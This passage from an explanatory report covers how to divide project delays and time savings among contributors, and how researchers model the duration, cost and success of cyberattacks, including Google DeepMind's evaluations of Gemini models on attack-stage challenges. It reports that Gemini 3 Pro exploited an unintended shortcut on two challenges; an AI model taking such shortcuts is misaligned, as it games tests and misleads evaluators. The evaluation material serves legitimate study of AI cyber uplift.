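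Bergantiños and Sánchez (2002), in *How to distribute costs associated with a delayed project*, took one rule from serial cost sharing, a method that protects people who ask for little from the costs of those who ask for a lot. Estévez-Fernández (2009), in *A Game Theoretical Approach to Sharing Penalties and Rewards in Projects*, illustrates the method with three people who ask for 2, 5 and 6 units, where *t* units cost *t*² + 100. If all three had asked for 2 units, the total of 6 would have cost 136, so each pays a third of that. If the two larger users had then asked for 5 each, the cost would have risen by 108, which those two split. The largest user's sixth unit adds the last 25, which that user pays alone. The three therefore pay 45.33, 99.33 and 124.33. In a late project, overruns replace the units, so a contractor with a short overrun does not help pay for the steeper charges that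 only a long one brings. Bergantiños and Sánchez's second rule uses the Shapley value.

Some researchers look for divisions in the core, the set of divisions that no group of contractors could reasonably reject. *A project game for PERT networks* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2007) and *Project games* (Estévez-Fernández, Borm and Hamers, 2007) take this approach to projects that depart from their plan. In one example from *Project games*, activities A and B run in parallel and C follows both. The three activities should take 3, 5 and 2 weeks but take 6, 9 and 3, so the project finishes five weeks late. No group may be assigned more delay than it contributed on any one route. C must therefore be assigned exactly one week, B between three and four, and A the remaining zero to one. The Shapley value assigns 0.5 weeks to A, 3.5 to B and 1 to C, which is in the middle of the permitted range.

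Estévez-Fernández and colleagues prove that their version of the game always has at least one such division. This depends on how they define what a group owes. The core is empty with the *v*(*S*) of the five-activity example, because no overrun causes a penalty by itself, so every contractor could object to paying anything.

Later papers argue for particular rules. *Consistency in PERT problems* (Bergantiños, Valencia-Toledo and Vidal-Puga, 2016) shows that the Shapley rule follows from a consistency requirement together with other conditions. Consistency means, roughly, that if some contractors pay their shares and leave, applying the same rule to what remains should not change the others' shares. *A polynomial rule for the problem of sharing delay costs in PERT networks* (2008) presents a weighted form of serial cost sharing that always lies in the core and is much quicker to compute than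 the Shapley value.

### Dividing a time saving

A single contractor can delay a whole project, but several contractors often have to save time for it to finish early, because every critical path has to become shorter. Estévez-Fernández and colleagues concluded that they could not divide time savings by simply reversing a game that divides delays.

In their example, activity B follows activity A and each takes two weeks, while C runs alongside them and takes three. The project should last four weeks. A and B then take one week each and C takes two, so the project finishes in two weeks. It would have taken three if C had not become faster, so one of the two weeks saved depends on C's improvement. But if we treat the fast durations as the plan and the slow ones as a delay, the core contains only one division, which assigns a week each to A and B and nothing to C.

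Their alternative divides the saving into layers. Shortening route A-B saves the first week without any change to C, but saving the second week requires shortening both routes. A group of activities is then credited only with what remains of each layer after subtracting all the time saved on activities outside the group. In this example, the three activities become interchangeable.

| How the two weeks are divided | A | B | C |
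|---|---|---|---|
| Core of the reversed delay game | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, with *v*(*S*) as the weeks saved if only the activities in *S* speed up | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value of the layered game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Every row uses the same durations, yet even the two Shapley rows differ, because they are based on different assumptions about what a group of activities could achieve without the rest. A Shapley share therefore means little unless the analyst states which game it comes from.

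In *A value for PERT problems*, Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga (2008) require that no department lose credit because another works faster, since a department that stood to lose credit might withhold information the other needs. The Shapley value in the middle row of the table fails this condition. If only B and C speed up, the project saves one week and B receives all the credit. If A speeds up too, B's credit falls to 0.83 weeks.

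Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga's own rule meets the condition by dividing time equally among the activities in each block of the network that cannot be split further. In their example, activity *a* comes first and *b* and *c* then run in parallel. Activity *a* goes from 5 weeks to 4, *b* from 6 to 3 and *c* from 7 to 6, and the project finishes two weeks early. The rule gives one week to *a* and half a week each to *b* and *c*, even though *b* was never on the critical path and its three-week improvement did not shorten the project. The Shapley value would give all of the second week to *c*. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga accept that their equal split does not suit every project.

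Estévez-Fernández adds two complications that any real speed-up would face. An early finish is useful only if whoever does the next activity can start sooner, so her model records how far ahead of plan each activity could begin. The reward also may not be proportional to the time saved. In one of her examples, finishing two weeks early earns 16, four weeks early 256 and six weeks early 276, so most of the money depends on the third and fourth weeks. Dividing the weeks first and then paying everyone the same amount per week would ignore how much more those two weeks are worth.

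These early-completion models are the closest published match to the case of a tool that speeds up several activities at once. But they were designed to divide a bonus after a project has ended, and a manager choosing which tool to buy needs to know beforehand how much time each one would save.

### Equal shares can hide different causes

Suppose a project consists of two parallel activities of four days each, and a new tool halves both. Halving only one saves no time, because the other still takes four days. Halving both saves two days. Whichever activity is shortened first contributes nothing to the saving, and the second contributes two days. Each activity's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders, which is one day.

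Two other projects lead to the same credits:

| Project | Saved by the first activity alone | Saved by the second alone | Saved by both | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two four-day activities in parallel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Two two-day activities in sequence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Two four-day activities in sequence, beside a six-day activity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 |

A manager who could speed up only one activity would save no time in the top project, one day in the middle one and two days in the bottom one. The shares are equally fair in all three projects, but they don't reflect this difference.

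A rule for sharing bills therefore probably doesn't identify causes as well. The shares of a bill must add up to the total, but the separate effects of several causes need not add up to their joint effect. In the bottom project, either improvement alone saves both days, while in the top project neither does. The Shapley value also weights every order of improvements equally, but real improvements arrive in a particular order, and the next decision depends on how much one more improvement would add to those already made.

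The Shapley value is an average of differences between values of *v*, and each difference is a causal effect if the network is right. That is why contractor 3 rightly paid nothing. But the average doesn't show which improvements depend on each other. An analyst can show this by reporting the separate effects beside the shares, along with the joint effect, which is the saving from both activities minus the sum of the savings from each alone. In the three projects, the joint effect is 2, 0 and −2 days.

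A study of AI uplift that speeds up one stage at a time measures only each stage's separate effect, so it would miss the two days saved in the top project. The same averaging can divide a change in the probability of success or in risk, and it hides the same information.

### The number of combinations

With two activities, an analyst needs *v* for only four combinations, including the one in which nothing changes. Each additional activity doubles that number. A project with 100 activities has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to evaluate.

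Researchers therefore estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues timed this estimation for their stochastic rule on a desktop computer, using 1,000 simulated projects to estimate each value of *v*. The errors below are average margins at the 95 per cent confidence level, relative to the share.

| Activities | Time for 1,000 orders | Error | Time for 10,000 orders | Error |
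|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 seconds | 13% | 3.5 minutes | 4% |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 13% | 22 minutes | 4% |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 19% | 3.3 hours | 6% |
| 300 | 2.2 hours | 28% | 22 hours | 9% |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 13% | 15 days | 4% |

Sampling ten times as many orders takes roughly ten times as long and cuts the error to about a third. Choosing the orders differently can also improve the estimates. *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (Illés and Kerényi, 2019) draws them in pairs, so that a participant whose contribution is unusually high in one order tends to have a low contribution in the other. This improved the estimates by almost 60 per cent on average in five of the eight test games. It worked best where a participant's contribution varied greatly with the order.

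Small projects do not need sampling, and the software by Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues samples only when a project has more than ten activities. Seven activities have 128 combinations, and a computer with a project network can calculate the project's length for all of them almost instantly. Without a reliable network, someone would have to find the 128 values by experiment.

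## Published models of how long an attack takes

Security researchers already model attacks as networks of this kind, mostly to compare defences rather than to measure what AI adds. Their models resemble project schedules, except that an attacker often has several ways to reach a goal and needs only one to work.

### Attack trees with durations

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, individual steps at the bottom, and junctions in between that show how the steps combine. If every step has a duration, three rules give the time needed to reach the goal.

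| How the parts combine | Time for the whole |
|---|---|
| Any one part is enough | The shortest part |
| All parts are necessary and can run in parallel | The longest part |
| All parts are necessary and must run in order | The sum of the parts |

The second and third rules are those of the critical path method. The first, which also applies when a team tries several designs and needs only one to work, changes which improvements save time. Suppose the museum can order its display cases from abroad, which takes 60 days, or have a local workshop design them in 20 days and build them in 55. The museum chooses the faster option and plans to open on day 60. If new software cuts the design work to two days, the workshop could deliver on day 57, and the museum could switch to it and open three days earlier. The critical path of the original plan would not show this saving, because the plan did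 not include the workshop. Alternatives also limit the harm from a delay. If the foreign order would arrive 30 days late, the museum can use the workshop instead and open only 15 days late, even without the software.

*Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2021) defines an attack as a set of steps and the order they must follow. An attack's duration is the length of its critical path. The minimal attack time is the shortest duration of any attack that reaches the goal.

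One published model uses a bank robbery as its worked example. Getting in takes 1.00 units of time and getting away takes 0.20. One way of opening the safe takes 0.67, while the other requires two tasks, done in parallel, that take 0.50 and 1.00. The two plans therefore take 1.87 and 2.20 in total, so the minimal attack time is 1.87.

### Why shared steps make the calculation hard

If each step appears in only one place in the tree, a computer can apply the three rules from the bottom up, once at each junction. The result can be wrong when two parts of the tree share a step. Suppose steps A, B and C take 2, 3 and 4 hours. One part of the tree requires A and then B, another requires B and then C, and the goal requires both parts. The rules give 5 hours for the first part and 7 for the second, so 7 for the whole, because in the second part they treat B as if it could start at time zero. But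 B has to wait for A, and C has to wait for B, so the correct total is 9 hours.

The rules can also overestimate. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives an example in which the goal requires both "A or B" and "B or C", and steps A, B and C cost 3, 2 and 4 respectively. The rules count B twice and give a cost of 4, although doing B once satisfies both requirements for 2. The same error can occur with time when one person does all the work, because the durations then add up as costs do.

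Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree. Shared steps do not distort the calculated minimal attack time if no steps have to happen in a fixed order, because counting a number twice does not change a minimum or a maximum.

For trees that have both shared steps and a fixed order, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga turn finding the minimal attack time into an optimisation problem. They give each point in the tree a completion time and write the three rules as constraints on those times. A junction where order matters counts as never completed if a later step starts before an earlier one has finished. They prove that the earliest completion time for the goal that satisfies the constraints is the minimal attack time. Extra variables, each 0 or 1, record which alternative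 the attacker takes, so that standard optimisation software can solve the problem. They also prove that an analyst can solve part of a tree separately and replace it with a single step, if that part connects to the rest only through its top point.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga tested the method on 2,400 artificial attack trees with up to 262 points, and the slowest took 19 seconds. Listing the candidate attacks one by one failed to finish within 10,000 seconds for almost 4 per cent of the trees with up to 160 points. Companies keep their own attack trees confidential, so the researchers joined small published trees and drew random durations where the originals had none. The test is good evidence that the calculation is practical, but it doesn't show how long real attacks take.

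### How many attackers it takes

The minimal attack time assumes that there are enough people to do all the parallel work. *Optimal Scheduling of Agents in ADTrees* (Arias, Olarte and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many are needed. It splits the work into units of equal length and takes the length of the critical path as the shortest possible schedule. If *l* of the *n* units lie on the critical path, the attack needs at least *n*/*l* people, rounded up, to finish in that time. The five-activity network has ten weeks of work and a critical path of six, so it needs at least two people. One can do activities 1 and 4 while the other does 3, 2 and 5, so two are enough and a third would not shorten the attack.

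If another part of the attack takes longer anyway, a slower alternative can be the better choice, because it may need fewer people without delaying the finish. Arias and colleagues therefore draw and schedule a separate network for each combination of alternatives and defences. They apply critical path scheduling directly to attacks, but they do not divide time savings among the steps or consider AI.

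### Estimating the time to compromise a system

An attack tree needs a duration for every step. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, estimated how long it takes to compromise one component of an industrial control system, given its number of known weaknesses and the attacker's skill. They distinguished three cases. The attacker may already have a working way to use one of the weaknesses, may have to find or develop one, or may have to wait for a new weakness or discover it. The expected time is a weighted average:

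*T* = *P* × *t*₁ + (1 − *P*)(1 − *u*) × *t*₂ + (1 − *P*) × *u* × *t*₃

*P* is the probability of the first case, *u* is the probability that the attacker can use none of the known weaknesses, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the expected times in the three cases. For an expert and a component with 11 known weaknesses, *P* is 0.41 and *u* is zero. With *t*₁ at 1 day and *t*₂ at 5.8 days, the overall expected time is 3.8 days.

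These inputs are weak. McQueen and colleagues chose one working day for *t*₁ "somewhat arbitrarily", after comparing an experiment that suggested about four hours with a published remark that suggested a few days. The 5.8-day figure came from a 2004 industry report. An expert on the team judged a sample of 20 weaknesses to estimate what share attackers at each skill level could use. The team acknowledged that they had not validated the resulting times. A later revision, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, addresses mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

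McQueen and colleagues also defined *T* as a measure of effort, assuming that the attacker works at a steady rate. But the third case can consist mostly of waiting, which takes time but little effort, so *T* mixes elapsed time with effort, and AI could affect the two differently.

The case study by McQueen and colleagues shows that removing most of a system's weaknesses can leave many on the easiest route of attack. Security work on a small control system removed 86 per cent of its known weaknesses, but the component on the easiest route still had 11 of its 19. The expected time to compromise that component rose from 2.9 days to 3.8 for an expert and from 55.5 to 79.1 for a novice. McQueen and colleagues put the increase at 13 to 30 per cent depending on skill, although their figures for novices imply 43 per cent.

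*Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small Scada Control System* models a whole attack by combining such estimates in a "compromise graph", where the points are stages of the attack and each connection has an expected time. Analysts then compare the shortest route with and without a defence, as *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) explains. An attacker needs to complete only one route, so the shortest one determines how long the attack takes, whereas a project takes as long as its longest path. The stages on the shortest route follow one another, so none of them has any slack.

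More recent work also uses time to locate an attacker. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) models where an attacker could be, given the last observed position, the time since then, and limits on total time and cost. If the cost limit is fixed, a longer time limit can add possible positions but cannot remove any.

### Models in which the attacker can lose ground

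*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) models an attack as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next move depends only on the current state. Unlike a compromise graph, this model can send the attacker back to an earlier stage. Every hour the attacker advances to the next state, stays in the same one, or has to start again because the defender has detected the attack.

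Their example has nine states, so an attack with no setbacks takes eight hours. They estimate that only about 4 per cent of attempts get through undetected. Their hourly probabilities imply an average of about 100 hours to the first success, because the attacker has to start again so often.

Restarts also change how much time a faster stage saves. Suppose three offices must approve a museum's loan request in turn. Each takes a week to decide and refuses half of the requests it sees, and after any refusal the museum starts again at the first office. A request with no refusals takes three weeks, but the average time to final approval is 14 weeks.

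| Change | Average weeks to approval | Weeks saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | – |
| First office decides immediately | 6 | 8 |
| Last office decides immediately | 12 | 2 |
| First office always approves | 10 | 4 |
| Last office always approves | 7 | 7 |

The first office handles an average of eight requests before one gets through, so cutting a week from each decision there saves eight weeks overall. The last office handles only two, so the same cut saves two weeks. Faster decisions therefore help most at the first office, while a higher chance of approval helps most at the last, where a refusal wastes the most work. A critical path calculation would show a saving of one week for a faster decision at either office and no saving for a higher chance of approval.

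Outkin and colleagues took their hourly probabilities from published research and expert opinion. They also built a second version of the model from MITRE's tests of twelve companies' detection products against an imitation of a known group's attack. They used the share of products that detected each part of the attack as the probability of detecting that part. This version has better evidence on detection but none on duration, because the tests did not measure how long an attacker might remain in one state. Its results are therefore measured in moves between states instead of hours.

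In one variant of the attack, the attacker got through uninterrupted about 80 per cent of the time against the weakest of three types of defender, 10 per cent against the middle one and 6 per cent against the strongest. In another variant, the strongest defender was more likely to detect the attacker in the final state (67 per cent compared with 42), but the attacker got through uninterrupted more often, about 20 per cent of the time, because detection was weaker at some earlier stages. Outkin and colleagues concluded that making a single step harder is not enough.

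The Markov chain also gives the share of time that an attacker who keeps trying would spend in each state. The share for the final state, where the attacker is ready to act, was close to 100 per cent against the weakest defender and about 5 and 2 per cent against the other two. A large share does not by itself identify a bottleneck, because it can mean that a stage is slow, that the attacker often has to repeat it, or that the defender rarely detects anyone there.

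### Delaying an adversary's project

Defenders can also use a project network to decide where a delay would do the most good. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project*, describe a contest between a defender with a limited budget for causing delays and an adversary who wants to finish as early as possible. The defender acts first. The adversary sees the delays and makes the best new schedule available. The defender therefore looks for

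the largest value, over all affordable sets of delays, of [the earliest finish the adversary can then achieve].

This is a two-level optimisation, because the defender has to solve the adversary's scheduling problem to evaluate each set of delays. For an activity *k* that leads from event *i* to event *j*, the adversary's schedule must satisfy

time of *j* ≥ time of *i* + *t*ₖ + *d*ₖ*x*ₖ − *e*ₖ.

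Here *t*ₖ is the normal duration, *d*ₖ is the delay the defender can cause, and *x*ₖ is 1 if the defender causes it and 0 otherwise. The adversary can spend money to shorten the activity by *e*ₖ, up to a limit, and may also be able to switch to a different technology.

Suppose an opponent can add two weeks to any one activity in the five-activity network. Delaying either activity 1 or activity 4 moves the finish from week 6 to week 8. But if the manager can replace activity 4 with another method that takes five weeks, delaying activity 4 moves the finish only to week 7. Delaying activity 1 still moves it to week 8, so it is the opponent's better choice. The original critical path contains both activities and does not show this difference.

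Brown and colleagues show that the problem's difficulty depends on what the adversary can do. If the adversary has only one technology and cannot pay to go faster, a step-by-step calculation can solve the problem for fairly large networks. If the adversary can pay to go faster, the problem is harder in the worst case. With alternative technologies, even checking one set of delays can be NP-hard, though they expect most real projects to have only a few alternatives.

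Brown, Wood and colleagues (2009) later used such a model for a nuclear weapons programme. The model requires the defender to know the adversary's activities, durations and options. An intelligence service may know these things about a large industrial programme it has studied for years, but a company usually knows much less about whoever might attack its network.

### How an attack differs from a construction project

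An attack differs from a construction project in other ways besides failed steps, repeated attempts and alternative routes. Some of an attacker's waits end only when someone at the target acts, so the attacker can't shorten them by working faster. Detection can also end the attempt.

| Feature | Minimal attack time (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga) | Compromise graph (McQueen and colleagues) | Markov chain (Outkin and colleagues) | Delayed project (Brown and colleagues) |
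|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Yes | No | Not in their example | Yes |
| Alternative routes | Yes | Yes | Not in their example | Yes |
| Failure and repetition | No | Only within a stage | Yes | No |
| Waiting set by the target | As a fixed duration | Not separately | As a state of uncertain length | As a fixed lag |
| Detection | No | No | Yes, with a return to the start | No |

Slack that would be harmless in a construction project may seriously harm an attacker who has already entered a network. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that more time between the first compromise and the final target gives the defender more chance to notice the attack. A shorter attack is therefore also more likely to succeed, so an analyst cannot estimate its duration and its chance of success separately.

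The two models with parallel work can show when a faster step merely adds slack, but they leave out failure and detection. The Markov example includes both, but its states form a single line, so none of its steps has slack. More general software exists. *QuADTool* (2024), for instance, can pass attack trees with random durations to programs that analyse timed systems with chance events. This analysis needs a probability distribution for each uncertain duration, and even the simpler models had to use random numbers or expert guesses for some durations.

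## Finding bottlenecks by each stage's share of effort

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind look at how much labour and money each stage of an attack has required, so they don't need to know how long each stage takes. They treat the stages that have required the most as the ones where AI could make the most difference. Google has since used the same approach to evaluate new models.

### From recorded attacks to a score

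The method starts from Rodriguez and colleagues' "cost collapse" argument. Some stages of an attack have always needed so much time, skill or equipment that only well-resourced groups could complete them. For example, finding a previously unknown flaw in software can take specialists months. If AI does most of that work, many more people will have the resources to carry out the attack.

The DeepMind team compares its method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a representative basket of goods, and the team proposes to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve. The method has four steps.

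The first step is to choose a basket of attacks. The team drew on over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as well as public databases of major incidents and advice from outside experts. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. Each had to be common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. Because of the last criterion, results from this basket probably overstate how much AI helps with attacks in general. The 12,000 records also show what attackers wanted help with, which is not always where AI helped them.

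In the second step, analysts look for the bottlenecks in each type of attack and judge how much easier AI could make those stages. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) explains that this also helps defenders decide where to use limited resources.

The third step is to design a test for each bottleneck in a simulated environment. The test should compare AI, or a person using it, with a baseline such as an unaided person or existing tools.

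The fourth step combines the results into a "cost differential score" for the model, possibly giving more weight to common attacks or critical stages. A higher score would mean the model could greatly reduce the cost of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues published no overall score for the first model they tested, but they did publish success rates and a chart of the stages where costs might fall.

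### What the experts estimated

To find out which stages are expensive, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google to estimate how many days of human work each stage of thirteen historical attacks would take without AI, and what other expenses it would involve. The team priced the labour at $500,000 a year, or $2,000 a day for 250 working days. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources.

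The last column below recalculates the shares for an attack in which AI has made weaponization free.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Share if weaponization were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious software | 35.9% | – |
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and studies the target | 19.2% | 29.8% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does other damage | 17.6% | 27.3% |
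| Exploitation | Triggers the malicious software | 9.8% | 15.2% |
| Delivery | Gets the software to the target | 8.3% | 12.9% |
| Command and control | Sets up a channel to the target | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting presence | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Four of the original averages are below 10 per cent, so they must include attacks in which that stage was not a bottleneck. The seven averages add up to 100.4 per cent, which suggests that each covers all the attacks. A stage with a low average may still have been a bottleneck in some attacks, and exploitation, at 9.8 per cent, very likely was.

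The averages in dollars are much less stable than the percentages. Including the attack on the software company SolarWinds raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. A single very expensive attack can dominate an average in dollars, but it has a limited effect on an average share because a stage's share of any attack cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the average share covers all thirteen attacks, leaving out SolarWinds would lower it by seven percentage points at most. The percentages are a better guide to a typical attack, but they give a cheap attack the same weight as one that cost millions.

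The estimates are also hard to check. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the same kind of exercise for more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, with only one or two experts estimating the costs of each. Attackers do not publish accounts, so the experts had to infer the spending from outside. The attacks were also chosen for their impact, which means they had all succeeded. If most groups give up at a difficult stage, the survey records only what the groups that got through spent on it.

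### What the 10 per cent threshold does

If effort were split equally among the seven stages, each would take about 14 per cent. A stage can therefore take less effort than average and still be a bottleneck under this definition. Every attack has at least one bottleneck, and an attack with evenly spread effort has seven.

The result also depends on how finely an analyst divides the attack. If weaponization were split into four equal parts, each would take about 9 per cent of the effort and none would count as a bottleneck, although the work would be the same. An analyst using the fifteen tactics of ATT&CK would probably find fewer bottlenecks at the same threshold than one using the seven stages of the kill chain.

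Which stages are bottlenecks also depends on the price of labour. Suppose a museum exhibition needs $20,000 of wall panels and ten days of work on the lighting. At $2,000 a day, the lighting and the panels each account for half the cost. At $200 a day, the lighting accounts for 9 per cent and is no longer a bottleneck. The survey uses a salary of $500,000, which is far more than many attackers earn, so it may overstate the share of stages that are mostly labour and understate the share that are mostly purchases.

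Reusing work has a similar effect. If an attacker could use the same software against ten targets, each attack would account for a tenth of the cost of preparing the software. Using the survey's averages, weaponization would then fall from 36 per cent of an attack's cost to about 5 per cent. So whether weaponization is a bottleneck depends on whether the analyst is calculating the cost of one attack or a campaign.

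A stage's share of effort also rises when AI reduces the effort another stage takes. In the last column of the table, exploitation and delivery rise above 10 per cent even though neither has become harder. A list of bottlenecks based on attacks without AI will therefore go out of date as attackers adopt AI, which is one reason to keep revising the basket.

### Turning shares into savings

Total cost is a sum, so the effect of cheaper stages is easy to calculate:

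share of the total cost saved = the sum, over all stages, of (the stage's share of the cost × the fraction of that stage's cost that AI removes).

If AI removed half the cost of weaponization and a quarter of the cost of reconnaissance, an attack with the average shares would become about 23 per cent cheaper. Making weaponization free would save 36 per cent, so the same budget would pay for about 56 per cent more attacks. This is Amdahl's law applied to cost, and it holds whether or not the stages run in parallel.

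Google DeepMind collected both inputs this calculation needs, the cost of each stage and its staff's estimate of the proportion AI could foreseeably automate. It used the results to interpret its tests of Gemini 3 Pro and to estimate how well its safeguards would work. But automating half the work in a stage does not necessarily halve its cost, because the attacker has to pay for the AI and may have to check its output.

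### How an early model scored

Rodriguez and colleagues commissioned 50 new challenges, each testing at least one skill they had identified as a bottleneck. In early 2025 they gave the challenges to an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, set up as an agent that could run up to 30 commands per attempt. The model succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16 per cent.

The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges. One version of the paper gives the total as 12, but the nine successes it lists and two trivial challenges, meant only to check that the model could follow instructions, add up to 11.

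| Skill group | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% |

If these four groups cover all 50 challenges, the percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 solved. One more success would then have doubled either of the two lowest rates, so the ranking is weak evidence about which skills the model was best at.

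Rodriguez and colleagues note that the model often made small errors in commands, which mattered more in long sequences, and that the operational security tasks usually did not need long sequences. The model may have done better on those tasks partly because they were shorter. In other failures, it stuck to generic strategies or tried small variations of the same approach. The team concluded that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor help significantly with a high-impact one.

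Gemini 2.0 Flash was credited with solving none of the 12 challenges rated hard, but Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them and Gemini 3 Pro 11. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, though the company's experts judged that it could probably have solved them without it. Some of the improvement may come from the number of attempts, because Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 200 at each challenge and counted one success as a solution. Agents released in 2026 can do considerably more.

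By then Google DeepMind had also built a second set of 13 challenges, each a simulated attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish, although it solved nearly all the hard challenges that each tested one bottleneck. From these results, the company concluded that the model had passed the early-warning threshold for cyber risk but had not reached the level at which the company expects severe additional harm.

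Neither set of scores measures how much effort AI saves. A model that solves 40 per cent of the challenges in a skill group does not remove 40 per cent of the effort in any stage, and the published tests had no group of people doing the same tasks without AI. Experts still have to judge how much effort a model with a given score would save.

Skills also do not correspond neatly to stages. Rodriguez and colleagues associate avoiding detection mainly with installation and with command and control, the two lowest-cost stages in the survey. Together these stages account for less than 10 per cent of the average attack's cost, so even eliminating that cost would reduce the total only slightly. Yet the team describes AI's help with avoiding detection as a substantial and underestimated threat. Both claims can be true because avoiding detection mainly raises an attack's chance of success, which a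 share of cost does not measure. Some of the work of avoiding detection may also fall under weaponization, the highest-cost stage in the survey.

### Why an expensive stage may not be a slow one

The experts estimated days of human work, and ten days can mean one person working for ten days or ten people working for one day. Converting those estimates into elapsed time would require knowing how many people worked on each stage, which stages overlapped and how long the attackers spent waiting.

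In the five-activity network, saving effort does not always save time. If one person works on each activity, activities 1 and 5 each take two of the ten weeks of labour, or 20 per cent. Halving either one saves a week of labour. Halving activity 1 also finishes the project a week sooner, but halving activity 5 only adds to its slack. By the 10 per cent definition, all five activities are bottlenecks, including the three with slack.

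A stage that is mostly waiting, like the delivery of the museum's display cases, can also delay the whole project while using almost no labour or money. Its share in a survey of labour and expenses is close to zero, so an evaluator who tested only the stages with the largest shares would miss it.

Effort equals elapsed time for someone who works alone and never has to wait. The survey's labour figures may therefore be a fair guide to how long an attack takes one person, but they are a poor guide for a large group working on several stages at once.

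### Who can afford to attack

The best argument for measuring effort is that cost determines who can attack. Suppose a museum has $100,000 for an exhibition that would cost $120,000. Software that saves $25,000 on the labels makes the exhibition possible, even if finishing the labels sooner would not bring the opening date forward. Similarly, AI that makes an attack cheaper can increase the number of attackers without making any attack faster.

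Haga, Meland and Sindre (2020) costed the kill chain for this purpose before DeepMind did. Their paper, *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs*, lists the resources an attacker needs at each stage, such as skills, equipment or software. The attacker must have every resource but can often choose between several ways of getting it, each with a lowest and a highest price. Adding up the cheapest options across all seven stages gives the minimum cost of the attack, and adding up the most expensive gives the maximum.

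Haga and colleagues also give every price a confidence rating between 0 and 1. For each resource, they average the ratings of the alternatives, then multiply these averages to get an overall rating for the attack. An attack with 20 resources, each rated 0.9, gets an overall rating of 0.12. The overall rating therefore falls as the model becomes more detailed, even if every price is well supported. They see it mainly as a way to compare attacks.

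Haga and colleagues use their own price estimates for an example attack on a ship's electronic chart system. Delivery is a major cost because the system is not connected to the internet, so the attacker needs physical access or an insider's help. In DeepMind's survey, delivery took only 8.3 per cent of the cost on average. A stage's share can depend heavily on the target, so an average over thirteen attacks may be wrong for any particular organisation.

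Haga and colleagues' software rules out a type of attacker if the attack costs too much, takes too long, requires too much technical skill, breaks laws the attacker would not break, or needs inside access the attacker does not have. They had first tried to identify likely attackers by comparing the total cost with each group's assumed wealth, but this did not work well. The wealthiest attacker is not always the most likely one. They assume that a terrorist group, for example, has plenty of money and patience but minimal technical skill. Making an attack cheaper would not help such a group if the attack still required an expert, but AI that supplied the expertise could make it possible.

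DeepMind's survey combines several of these limits into one monetary cost. Because it applies a single salary to all work, a day of routine work costs the same as a day of rare expertise. The calculation also assumes that an attacker with enough money can hire either kind of worker. This assumption is reasonable for a government agency but much less so for a novice, who may have plenty of time but no access to experts. For a novice, a stage that takes one day of expert work can be the bottleneck even if its share of the cost is far below 10 per cent.

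## Attributing uplift in models of attack success

A survey of costs shows what successful attackers spent at each stage, but not how often others failed there. Murray and colleagues, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI, estimate each stage's chance of success with and without AI, then use the Shapley value to divide the increase among the stages. Their nine models cover attacks ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's top cyber unit. The models contain no project network, so the team can attribute changes in risk and the probability of success to particular stages, but not changes in duration.

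### Risk as a product

Each model calculates the expected damage in a year by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. In the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does about $0.8 million of damage. That comes to 128 successful attacks and $102 million of damage a year.

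The models base the probability of success on ATT&CK tactics rather than attack trees. A tree drawn for one typical network would represent other networks badly, and experts might not be able to supply all the estimates it needed. The models include only tactics where failure would ruin the whole attack. The ransomware model, for example, leaves out persistence because a fast attack can do without it.

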